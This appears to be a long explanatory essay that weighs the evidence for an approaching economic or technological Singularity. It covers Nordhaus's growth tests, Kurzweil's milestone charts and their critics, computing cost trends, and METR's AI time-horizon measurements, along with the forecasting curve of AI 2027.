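William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, looked for signs of an approaching Singularity in American data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines a Singularity as a growth rate that rises without limit, and for practical purposes sets the threshold at 20 per cent a year.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily producers can use information technology in place of labour and other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1, businesses respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that its share of total costs rises. Computing eventually makes up nearly the whole economy, which then grows at the same rate as computing. When the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the inputs that improve slowly limit growth.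 In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth looks ordinary for decades and then rises sharply after about seventy years.

Even this curve never reaches infinity. Nordhaus's growth rate rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model. Wages also rise, and in year 80 they are growing by 200 per cent a year, whereas in Hanson's model they collapse. The wage results differ because Nordhaus's machines are never a perfect replacement for workers, so the little work left for people becomes extremely valuable.

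| What would show an approaching Singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | A peak in the 1950s, then a slowdown; 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
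| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology becoming a larger share of capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use information technology | No broad sign of them | Negative |

Two of the six tests came out positive, both weakly. (An earlier draft had a slightly different list, and Futurism reported two out of seven.) Nordhaus extended the two positive trends, estimated that the Singularity was about a century or more away, and concluded that it was "not near". The introduction to the 2021 journal version, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), adds that the tests could give early warning.

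In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson praised Nordhaus's tests as a standard for others to meet but pointed out that they covered only one possible model. A jump under Hanson's own model would be much harder to detect in advance. In the model's simplest form, growth and labour's share of income stay constant until machines become cheaper than workers, and then both change at once. Nordhaus's tests could not detect that change beforehand, but they are good evidence against a slow build-up that was already visible by 2015, when his data end.

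A forum user in *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the tests as evidence against an early Singularity, and on economic arguments alone would probably have put the chance of one by 2100 below half. But the user did not find Nordhaus's method inherently more trustworthy than Roodman's hyperbolic model, because Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and made strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. Roodman's model, which predicted infinite output around 2047, did not account for the tendency of slow periods to persist. The user guessed that including this tendency would delay the date by at least twenty to forty years.

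### The tasks that stay slow

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones explained how machines could take over almost every task without growth speeding up. They started from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy because their products get so cheap. People then spend a growing share of their money on things that remain hard to improve. Growth may therefore depend more on essential industries that improve slowly than on those that improve quickly.

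They put this into a "weak link" model, in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and machines do half of all tasks at no cost and without limit. Workers move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour as before, but output is still at most four times what people would produce alone. The ceiling rises to 100 times with 90 per cent of tasks automated and 10,000 times with 99 per cent, and it disappears only when machines do every task.

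How fast the ceiling rises matters more than its level. If 1 per cent of the tasks still left to people becomes automated each year, the ceiling rises by about 2 per cent a year, much like growth in rich countries today. If 10 per cent does, the ceiling rises by 23 per cent a year, which would pass Nordhaus's threshold. In Aghion and colleagues' example, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, and growth is steady. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income when almost no tasks are left for them, because those tasks are essential and expensive. Essential tasks that have not been automated could hold back research in the same way.

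People who expect explosive growth mostly reply that no work will be left that needs people. An article from the Niskanen Center notes that the economy already invests part of its output in new machines, which increase output and pay for more machines. Growth from this process is limited because each machine adds less when there are no extra people to work with it. The article argues that advanced AI would "close the loop" by supplying the workers. Tom Davidson, who in 2021 examined the case for growth above 30 per cent a year, similarly argued that machines able to replace labour could bring back the accelerating growth of the distant past.

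The same Niskanen Center article gives a reason to think some human jobs would survive. Yoga videos haven't replaced yoga teachers and seem to have increased demand for them, because customers want a person. Hanson also allowed for such jobs. When he reserved a fifth of labour's original weight for work only people can do, the economy in his model doubled every 27 months instead of every 18, which is still extraordinarily fast. But he assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, so those jobs kept a fixed share of the economy. In the weak-link model, spending on them would grow as everything else became cheaper, and they would slow growth much more. The disagreement depends on how many tasks people will keep and how badly the rest of the economy needs those tasks, and nobody has measured either well.

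### Growth up to 2026

Measured output shows no jump so far. World output grew by a little over 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that would double it in a little over twenty years. Labour productivity in American business rose by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but about as fast as in the late 1990s. One of Hanson's early forecasts has clearly failed. In his paper on machine intelligence, he reported a median projection that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, though he warned of large uncertainties.

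Some recent work suggests that even steady exponential growth is too optimistic a baseline. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. He too found jumps, around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly gains became larger. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reached the same result across countries and periods, and found that professional forecasts fit the additive pattern better. If they are right, growth still changes pace suddenly at times, but between those changes productivity rises in a straight line rather than exponentially.

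Spending on AI and the revenue of AI companies have grown far faster than any of these figures, but they measure different things. A new data centre adds to national output in the year it is built, even if it never makes anyone more productive, though the value of any imported chips is subtracted. Revenue also overstates AI's contribution to output, because much of it comes from other businesses, which already include the cost in the price of their own products.

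A fast-growing sector can also have little effect on total growth for years. If a sector makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3 per cent, it adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, about 1.4 points in the fifth and more than 9 in the eighth. Early on, a new growth mode would look just like an ordinary boom in one industry. Hanson thought that such booms almost always slow down when they are limited by the size of the whole economy, and that only very rarely does one raise the rest of the economy to its own growth rate.

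## Do charts of historical milestones show acceleration?

Population and output are at least quantities, even if the early estimates are poor. The chart that persuaded many of Kurzweil's readers plots a looser measure, the time between one important event and the next. It appears to show steady acceleration over almost four billion years, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. But people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, which alone would produce the same pattern even if the pace of events had never changed.

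### Reading the "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil plotted each event as a point. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

When the line drops one step for every step it moves towards the present, the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the event's age. Kurzweil's caption gives the examples of two billion years from the origin of life to cells and fourteen years from the personal computer to the Web. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and the personal computer was nearly thirty years old in 2005, so both gaps are about half the event's age.

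If every gap were exactly half the time remaining until the present, infinitely many events would fit before it. The straight line therefore represents hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth, and it reaches infinity on the day someone draws the chart, not in 2045. In *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, the journalist Kevin Drum (2005) noticed that Kurzweil's points stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that a major invention should be arriving about once a week.

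Kurzweil replied to Drum that a line on this kind of chart cannot extend into the future, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present has no future dates. He said he had drawn the chart only to show that the pace had accelerated in the past. That is a fair answer, but it means the chart is not a countdown to a future event, despite its title.

### Where the points came from

Kurzweil chose the events on the first chart himself. He took many of the dates from research papers, and the source list on his website, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cites articles in *Science* on the earliest traces of life. The dispute is about which events belong on the chart. To show that his choice didn't matter, he plotted fifteen lists of events together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist and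 forecaster Theodore Modis had already gathered most of these lists.

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, wanted to measure how complexity had grown since the Big Bang. Nobody had a usable measure of complexity, so he defined one through time:

importance = added complexity × time until the next milestone

If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next one. A milestone would therefore add ten times as much complexity if the next one came after 50 years rather than 500.

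Modis first tried this on 20 milestones he and his colleagues had thought of, and critics suspected bias. So he collected twelve lists by other people and added one of his own, for a total of 302 dates. He sorted the dates into periods that get logarithmically longer further back in time, chosen so that each contained one cluster. The peaks of these clusters became the dates of 28 "canonical" milestones.

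Kurzweil wrote that the merging removed noise, but it also helped produce the pattern. If each period contains one milestone and the periods get steadily shorter towards the present, the milestones must get closer together.

The separate lists show much less acceleration in historical times. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, so each second stands for about 475 years. He listed one entry for each of the last ten seconds, so his milestones over the past 4,800 years are all about 500 years apart. The museum's list has writing 6,300 years ago, the pyramids 4,600 years ago and Columbus's voyage 508 years ago, so its gaps get longer. The *Britannica* list covers the history of life and contains no technology.

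Of the twelve outside lists, only Sagan's reached the twentieth century. Modis made his own list partly to fill this gap, so the recent end of the line, which matters most for technology, depends heavily on his choices. He also asked the Nobel prizewinning biochemist Paul Boyer for the 25 most significant milestones. Boyer's last two were that human activities devastate other species and that humans disappear. Modis left both out as "futuristic".

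### Modis's own forecast

Modis did not think his data implied a Singularity. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the complexity added by each successive milestone, and preferred the logistic. Its midpoint fell around 1990, so he thought the rate of change had just peaked and was about to fall. He forecast the next three world-changing milestones for around 2038, 2083 and 2152.

Modis gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent, so the data ruled out neither. The two curves differ noticeably only over the last few milestones. He put modern physics, the car and the aeroplane about 100 years before he wrote, DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy about 50 years before, and the internet and the human genome about five. The gaps of 50 and 45 years are nearly equal, which favours a curve that is levelling off. But the evidence for this slowdown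 is only three milestones, and because most of the recent ones appeared on only one list, he assigned their margins of error arbitrarily.

As further support, Modis applied the same method to thirteen evolutionary transitions chosen by another writer, Richard Coren, and got a midpoint around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, although the two dates are 130 years apart.

On the exponential curve, the next gaps between milestones would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years and so on, and every future milestone would arrive within 26 years. Modis thought this absurd and counted it against the exponential. This happens because the curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. In calendar time it has a finite-time singularity, which Modis, like von Foerster, placed around 2026.

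About twenty years later, Modis checked his forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. The exponential curve, starting from the internet milestone, had predicted further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. This test is not very decisive, because Modis both made the forecasts and decided what counted as a milestone. Someone who favoured the exponential could point to the smartphone in 2007, CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

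The update put the next logistic milestone around 2033 and suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counted AI as a milestone, about as important as the internet, and expected the next around 2050 to 2052. If the AI milestone belongs in the early 2020s, it came about ten years earlier than the update predicted. It also came less than thirty years after the internet milestone, compared with 45 years for the previous gap, so by Modis's own measure change had not slowed after 1990.

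Modis has also moved the date of his peak. In 2002 he placed it about ten years in the past, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he writes that complexity may be at its peak now and that the slowdown may begin soon.

Modis had also assumed that a single law had governed complexity since the Big Bang. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, instead describes development as slowing over the universe's first few billion years. Physicists list many events in the first few minutes after the Big Bang, but on Kurzweil's scale they would all fall at almost the same point.

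### How a steady history produces a straight line

Suppose that equally important events have happened once every ten years for 100,000 years, so nothing has accelerated. A writer who wants to cover the whole period on one page chooses an event from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10.

| Event on the list, years ago | Years until the next event on the list | Equally important events left out in between |
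|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 8,999 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 899 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 89 |
| 100 | 90 | 8 |

Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the event before it, so the points lie exactly on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The acceleration comes entirely from the last column.

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), derived this result in general. If a writer spaces events evenly along a logarithmic timeline, the age of each event is a constant multiple of the age of the next, and so is the gap between them. A line with this property accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in Modis's data. The post argued that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the previous century as people now list for the twentieth, whereas a modern writer might list only the Reformation for that earlier century.

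In Modis's terms, the objection is that recent milestones are less important than old ones. If the standard for inclusion is lower for more recent events, the gaps between milestones will shrink even when complexity grows at a constant rate.

Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) imagined someone drawing the chart in 1906, with the printing press 450 years ago, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70 and the telephone 30. Most of the gaps between one event and the next are again about half the age of the earlier event, and the line now heads for 1906. The blogger chose these events a century later, so a list actually made in 1906 would be a better test. But if history were accelerating towards a fixed date in the 2040s, a chart drawn in 1906 should level off before it reached 1906.

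The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to the older part of the chart, which includes the first mammals, primates, apes and members of the genus *Homo*. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), he pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions. "Were they on course to the Singularity?" he asked. "Are they still?" Each of these groups falls within the one before, so it must be younger. The cattle family is roughly twenty million years old, its genus *Bos* a few million, and domestic cattle about ten thousand. On Kurzweil's axes, these dates would seem to show acceleration too.

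Kurzweil (2006) answered the charge that he had picked points to fit his line by citing the other lists, whose compilers "were not thinkers who were trying to prove or disprove my point". This is a good defence against the suspicion that he had cheated, but it doesn't answer the objection about memory, because combining many lists only cancels out errors that differ between lists. All the compilers were modern people writing for modern readers, and most of them were telling the story of how humans came to exist. They would all have left out more of the distant past, so we would expect their lists to agree if the objection is right.

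History may still have accelerated even if the objection is right. Few people would believe that a typical thousand years of the Old Stone Age contained as many important inventions as the last thousand. But the evidence for acceleration has to come from quantities that don't depend on what a writer finds memorable, such as population, and the chart adds almost nothing to it.

### Innovations per head

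Population growth could explain much of the recent part of the line, since in Kremer's model more people have more ideas even if nobody becomes more inventive. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy laboratory who did this work independently, therefore counted innovations per person.

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each year by world population. The rate was highest in the decade centred on 1845, and a bell-shaped curve fitted to the yearly figures peaked in 1873. He forecast that by 2024 the rate would fall below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate reached during the Dark Ages.

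Jonathan Huebner estimated from the area under his bell curve of innovation rates that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. But the area under any bell curve is finite, so he assumed a limit by choosing that shape. He also suggested that the limit might lie in human brains rather than in the economics of technology, in which case AI could remove it.

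Progress can speed up overall even as the rate per person falls, if population grows quickly enough. Huebner's formula implies about 22 important developments a year worldwide in 1873, about 41 in 1980 and about 23 in 2024. The fall in the total since 1980, rather than the fall per person, would be the evidence against acceleration.

The book seems to favour recent events. He noted that it lists 37 separate space shuttle events, for example. That bias should have made the decline he found look smaller than it was. But the book could also undercount recent inventions, because historians may need decades to recognise which ones mattered.

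Huebner also counted patents granted to Americans per head, and found a peak in 1916. According to Reason (2005), John Smart, the organiser of the Accelerating Change conferences, replied that newer figures showed the rate had recovered to 95 per cent of that peak. The rate has since passed it, which undermines this part of Huebner's evidence, although patent numbers also depend on the law and on how eagerly companies file.

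Smart also argued that much progress now goes unseen. A list of major inventions may count the car only once, even though a Toyota Prius contains very different technology from a Model T. But manufacturers also made unseen improvements to looms and steam engines in the nineteenth century. Smart's argument therefore supports acceleration only if the hidden share of progress has grown, which someone would have to measure.

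Later checks have supported parts of Huebner's case. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that in 2012 Woodley compared Huebner's index with figures the political scientist Charles Murray had collected for another purpose, and found a correlation of 0.865. But Murray's figures stop in 1950, so they cannot confirm the steep decline Huebner claimed for the years since.

A study in *Nature* covered the later period, using 3.9 million patents and 45 million papers. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* summarises its result as a fall in innovation of at least 90 per cent. The researchers measured whether later work cites a paper or patent without also citing the older work that the paper or patent built on, a sign that it has replaced the older work. The average score fell steeply, but the number of high-scoring works stayed roughly constant because researchers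 were publishing far more. Critics have argued that documents with missing reference lists account for much of the fall.

The economist Benjamin Jones studied the age at which people do their best work. According to NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, the average age of great achievement rose by about eight years over the twentieth century, after allowing for field and nationality. People were also older when they received their first patents. One plausible reason is that newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. If so, each further advance would take more human effort, whether or not the total number of advances is still rising.

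## Has progress in computing and AI been exponential or faster?

Computing power per dollar grew faster than exponentially over the twentieth century, but most of the acceleration came in two jumps, and growth has slowed since about 2005. Measured progress in AI, by contrast, sped up around 2024. Neither record looks like steep hyperbolic growth, although the AI record is too short to rule out a mild form of it.

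### The price of a calculation

Kurzweil based his claim of double exponential growth on 49 machines, while Nordhaus (2007) used 253 in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. His unit of speed was a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He calculated the speed of old machines from how long they took to do an addition, and that of recent ones from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. He also included the yearly cost of owning and running a machine, not just its purchase price. Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

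Hardly any of that fall came before the Second World War. The best machines of the time were only ten to a hundred times faster than a person, and Nordhaus estimated from a statistical test that the trend broke in 1944. The table shows how many years the cost of a calculation took to halve. Kurzweil's figures come from the formula he fitted to his own data, evaluated at the midpoint of each period after 1945.

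| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Nordhaus's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | 4.1, falling to 2.4 | no clear fall in cost |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A double exponential needs halving times that shrink steadily. In Nordhaus's figures, they lengthened for three decades after the Second World War, dropped sharply around 1985 and then lengthened slightly. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period in the 1960s and 1970s and left it as an open question. The two columns still end at nearly the same value, so comparing only the start and end of the century would show the acceleration Kurzweil described.

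Some of this unevenness may come from the measurements. Nordhaus warned of large errors before 1945. He also thought his index probably understated progress, because modern computers do things that no earlier machine could do at any price. Results also depend on the benchmark. When he compared two benchmarks on the same 30 computers over the same eleven months, one showed improvement of 38 per cent a year and the other 24 per cent. Errors of that size could hide a modest acceleration within a decade, but they are too small to turn a halving time of 1.5 years into 3.2.

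### After the clocks stalled

Until about 2004, chips followed a pattern called Dennard scaling. As transistors shrank, each one needed less power, so a chip of a given area used about the same power however many transistors it held. When this stopped, packing in more transistors meant more heat, and clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, soon stalled. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on one chip, which helps only with work that can be split into parts.

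Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tracked the price of computing through this change. The table expresses their rates as the number of years it took for the cost of computing to halve.

| What they measured | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, many tasks at once | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Ordinary processors, one task at a time | 2.7 | 4.8 | about 12, very uncertain |
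| Graphics processors (from 2006) | – | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Kurzweil's formula, for comparison | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The first two rows use whole-number arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their figures for ordinary processors show a marked slowdown after 2005 on most benchmarks. Kurzweil's formula predicts a more than 150-fold improvement from 2015 to 2022, but graphics processors improved less than fourfold over that period.

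Kurzweil was right that a new kind of hardware would take over when progress in the old kind slowed. Graphics processors, designed for video games, became the main hardware for machine learning at about the right time. How much this helped depends on how much of the world's computing they do. Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions about that share and got combined halving times of 16, 5 and 3.6 years for 2015 to 2022. Even the shortest is about three times as long as the halving time Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006, so the new hardware did not restore the old pace.

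Prices are also an imperfect measure of technology. On one benchmark, the cost of computing rose after 2015, which Coyle and Hampton attribute partly to demand from users such as AI developers and partly to pandemic chip shortages. AI chips also save money by doing less precise arithmetic. Switching to lower precision gives a one-off gain rather than a faster rate of improvement, since the trends are similar at different levels of precision. The total computing used to train AI has grown much faster than the price of computing has fallen, because companies have spent far more on it.

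### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's 2045 date in *MIT Technology Review*, focusing more on software than hardware. They wrote that no law guaranteed the trends would continue, and that faster machines would be useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the three ways they considered to get that software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They doubted that any of these would work by 2045.

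Their best-known argument concerned understanding the brain. They held that as scientists look more closely at a natural system, they find more exceptions and need more specialised knowledge to explain it, so progress slows, an effect they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they reported that researchers find more variation among neurons the more closely they look, and that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more". If they are right, understanding of the brain could grow slowly even while data about it grows exponentially.

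Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, and accused him of underestimating exponential growth. Halfway through the project to sequence the human genome, researchers had finished about 1 per cent of it, and critics thought the project was failing. But the amount was doubling every year, and 1 per cent is only seven doublings from completion. Kurzweil also argued that a simulation need not model every detail. An engineer could simulate a pancreas by working out what one insulin-producing cell does and repeating that function. He thought the brain was similarly repetitive.

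On software, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster computers sped it up about 1,000 times, and better methods sped it up about another 43,000 times. If all software improved like that, Vinge's half-joking rule that software falls far behind hardware would be wrong.

Both of Kurzweil's examples are tasks that people already knew how to do. Reading out a genome is a matter of speed, and so is solving a planning problem already written as equations. Allen and Greaves were talking about finding out how something works, and nobody has managed to chart progress in that. Neuroscience has moved slowly, as they expected, but this did not hold AI back as their argument suggested it would, because AI developers mostly built their systems from scratch.

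### What it cost to keep Moore's law going

The complexity brake was proposed without numbers, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) supplied some for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, growing 35 per cent a year. They found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so it represents how many the money could have hired rather than a headcount.

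They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity that year is 35 per cent. By 2014, it took 18 times as many researchers to produce the same growth, so productivity had fallen to about 1.9 per cent, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s.

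Over those 43 years transistor density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling needed roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If the difficulty of each doubling depends only on the density already reached, then keeping the number of researchers at its 1971 level would have made growth slower than exponential. Density would have grown about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight.

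Sceptics can therefore say that chips never improved exponentially by themselves. Companies kept the line on the chart straight by expanding research about 7 per cent a year, and no industry can do that for ever when the world's population grows by less than 1 per cent. The IBM scientist Randy Isaac had described Moore's law as a "set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil quoted this view in 2001 but looked for a deeper explanation. The new figures fit Isaac's description well, since the companies added researchers about as fast as they needed to stay on schedule.

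Kurzweil can reply that rising investment was in his theory from the start. Chip progress also stayed exponential at a steady rate for over forty years while the work became much harder, which few people would have predicted from the difficulty alone. But the evidence goes against his equations, in which growing investment raises the growth rate. In the chip industry, it only kept the rate from falling.

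### How long a task can an AI finish?

Progress in AI has no natural unit like calculations per dollar, so METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures it by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Researchers timed human experts on tasks, mostly in software and research, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model spends on them.

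METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model and release date | Time horizon in minutes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

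The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new set of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, still much shorter than the long-run average.

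The three falling doubling times METR reports are not enough to show hyperbolic growth, because they cover overlapping periods that all end at the same point. They could come from a single increase in the growth rate in about 2024, with exponential growth before and after it. If a quantity doubles every 200 days for 1,000 days and then every 100 days for another 1,000, its growth speeds up only once. Yet its average doubling time is 133 days over the whole period, 120 over the last 1,500 days and 100 over the last 1,000.

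A second measure supports that reading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before, and has kept rising at a fairly steady rate. If growth were hyperbolic, the rate should have kept increasing. The index's points are steps on a statistical scale with no natural zero, so it can show that progress got faster or slower, but a doubling time for the score has no meaning.

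The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* offers an explanation for a single change of slope. Around 2024, AI companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. Spending that starts low can multiply very quickly, but only until it becomes a large part of the budget. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, which would make the speed-up another of Kurzweil's S-curves.

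### At the edge of the test

Later results have shown no slowdown. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher explained that the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making her forecasts, she thought they were much too conservative. By May 2026, METR's chart included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

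"At least" matters here, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model passes most of those, testers have to estimate its horizon by extending the fitted curve beyond the tested tasks. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

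According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), errors in the human times probably inflate the 50 per cent horizon for the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the figures for leading models by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 30 per cent cut equals only about a month and a half of progress. But because the error is largest for the newest models, it also makes the recent part of the curve too steep, and this is the part on which evidence of acceleration depends.

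The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. So a doubling every few months describes only one family of tasks, the one where companies have most reason to improve their models.

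### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One of the methods behind its dates extended METR's trend. Some of the simulated futures used an ordinary exponential, but in others each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If *T* is the length of the first doubling and *H*₀ the horizon at the start, the horizon after time *t* is

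H = H₀ / (1 − t/(10T))^6.58

The exponent is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. When *t* reaches 10*T*, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. This is a mild finite-time singularity, in which the growth rate rises with roughly the 0.15 power of the horizon. The table shows the difference this makes when the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Months elapsed | Exponential | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
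|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 times the start | 8 times |
| 24 | 40 times | 150 times |
| 36 | 256 times | about 40,000 times |
| 45 | about 1,000 times | infinite |

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. He objected that the infinity was built into the equation before anyone looked at data, and that the reasons for choosing this curve were weak. He also found that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly, and that a graph the group had used in public did not match the one in the model.

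The starting point also matters little on a curve like this. With exponential growth, an AI that starts at one-minute tasks instead of one-hour tasks reaches tasks of a month's work about 27 months later. With the shrinking doublings, it gets there less than ten months later, because all the doublings together fit within 45 months wherever they start. The model's forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed 10 per cent than on how capable AI is today.

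Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who had built the model, accepted some of the criticisms and revised it, but they defended its general shape. They argued that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so it is not absurd for the horizon to become infinite at some date, as it would be for a population. They also thought later doublings might be easier, because someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one. The point about the definition is correct and answers the simplest objection, but it doesn't support this particular curve, since the horizon could grow exponentially for years and exceed that rate only at the end.

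The group replaced the model in December 2025. In the new version, each doubling can still be easier or harder than the last. But its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

METR's January 2026 figures fit the disputed curve better than the data titotal had. The horizon doubled six and a half times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and if each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, the doubling time halves over that span. That is close to the drop METR reported, so the mild hyperbola fits about as well as a single change of slope. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 with a doubling time of 89 days, the hyperbola would reach infinity in spring 2028. At the end of 2026 it would give a horizon of about 280 working hours, compared with 120 for an exponential that kept doubling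 every 89 days. Both are far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure, and the gap between them is proportionally no larger than the gap between METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and the upper end of its margin of error.

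## Would machines that improve machines cause a runaway?

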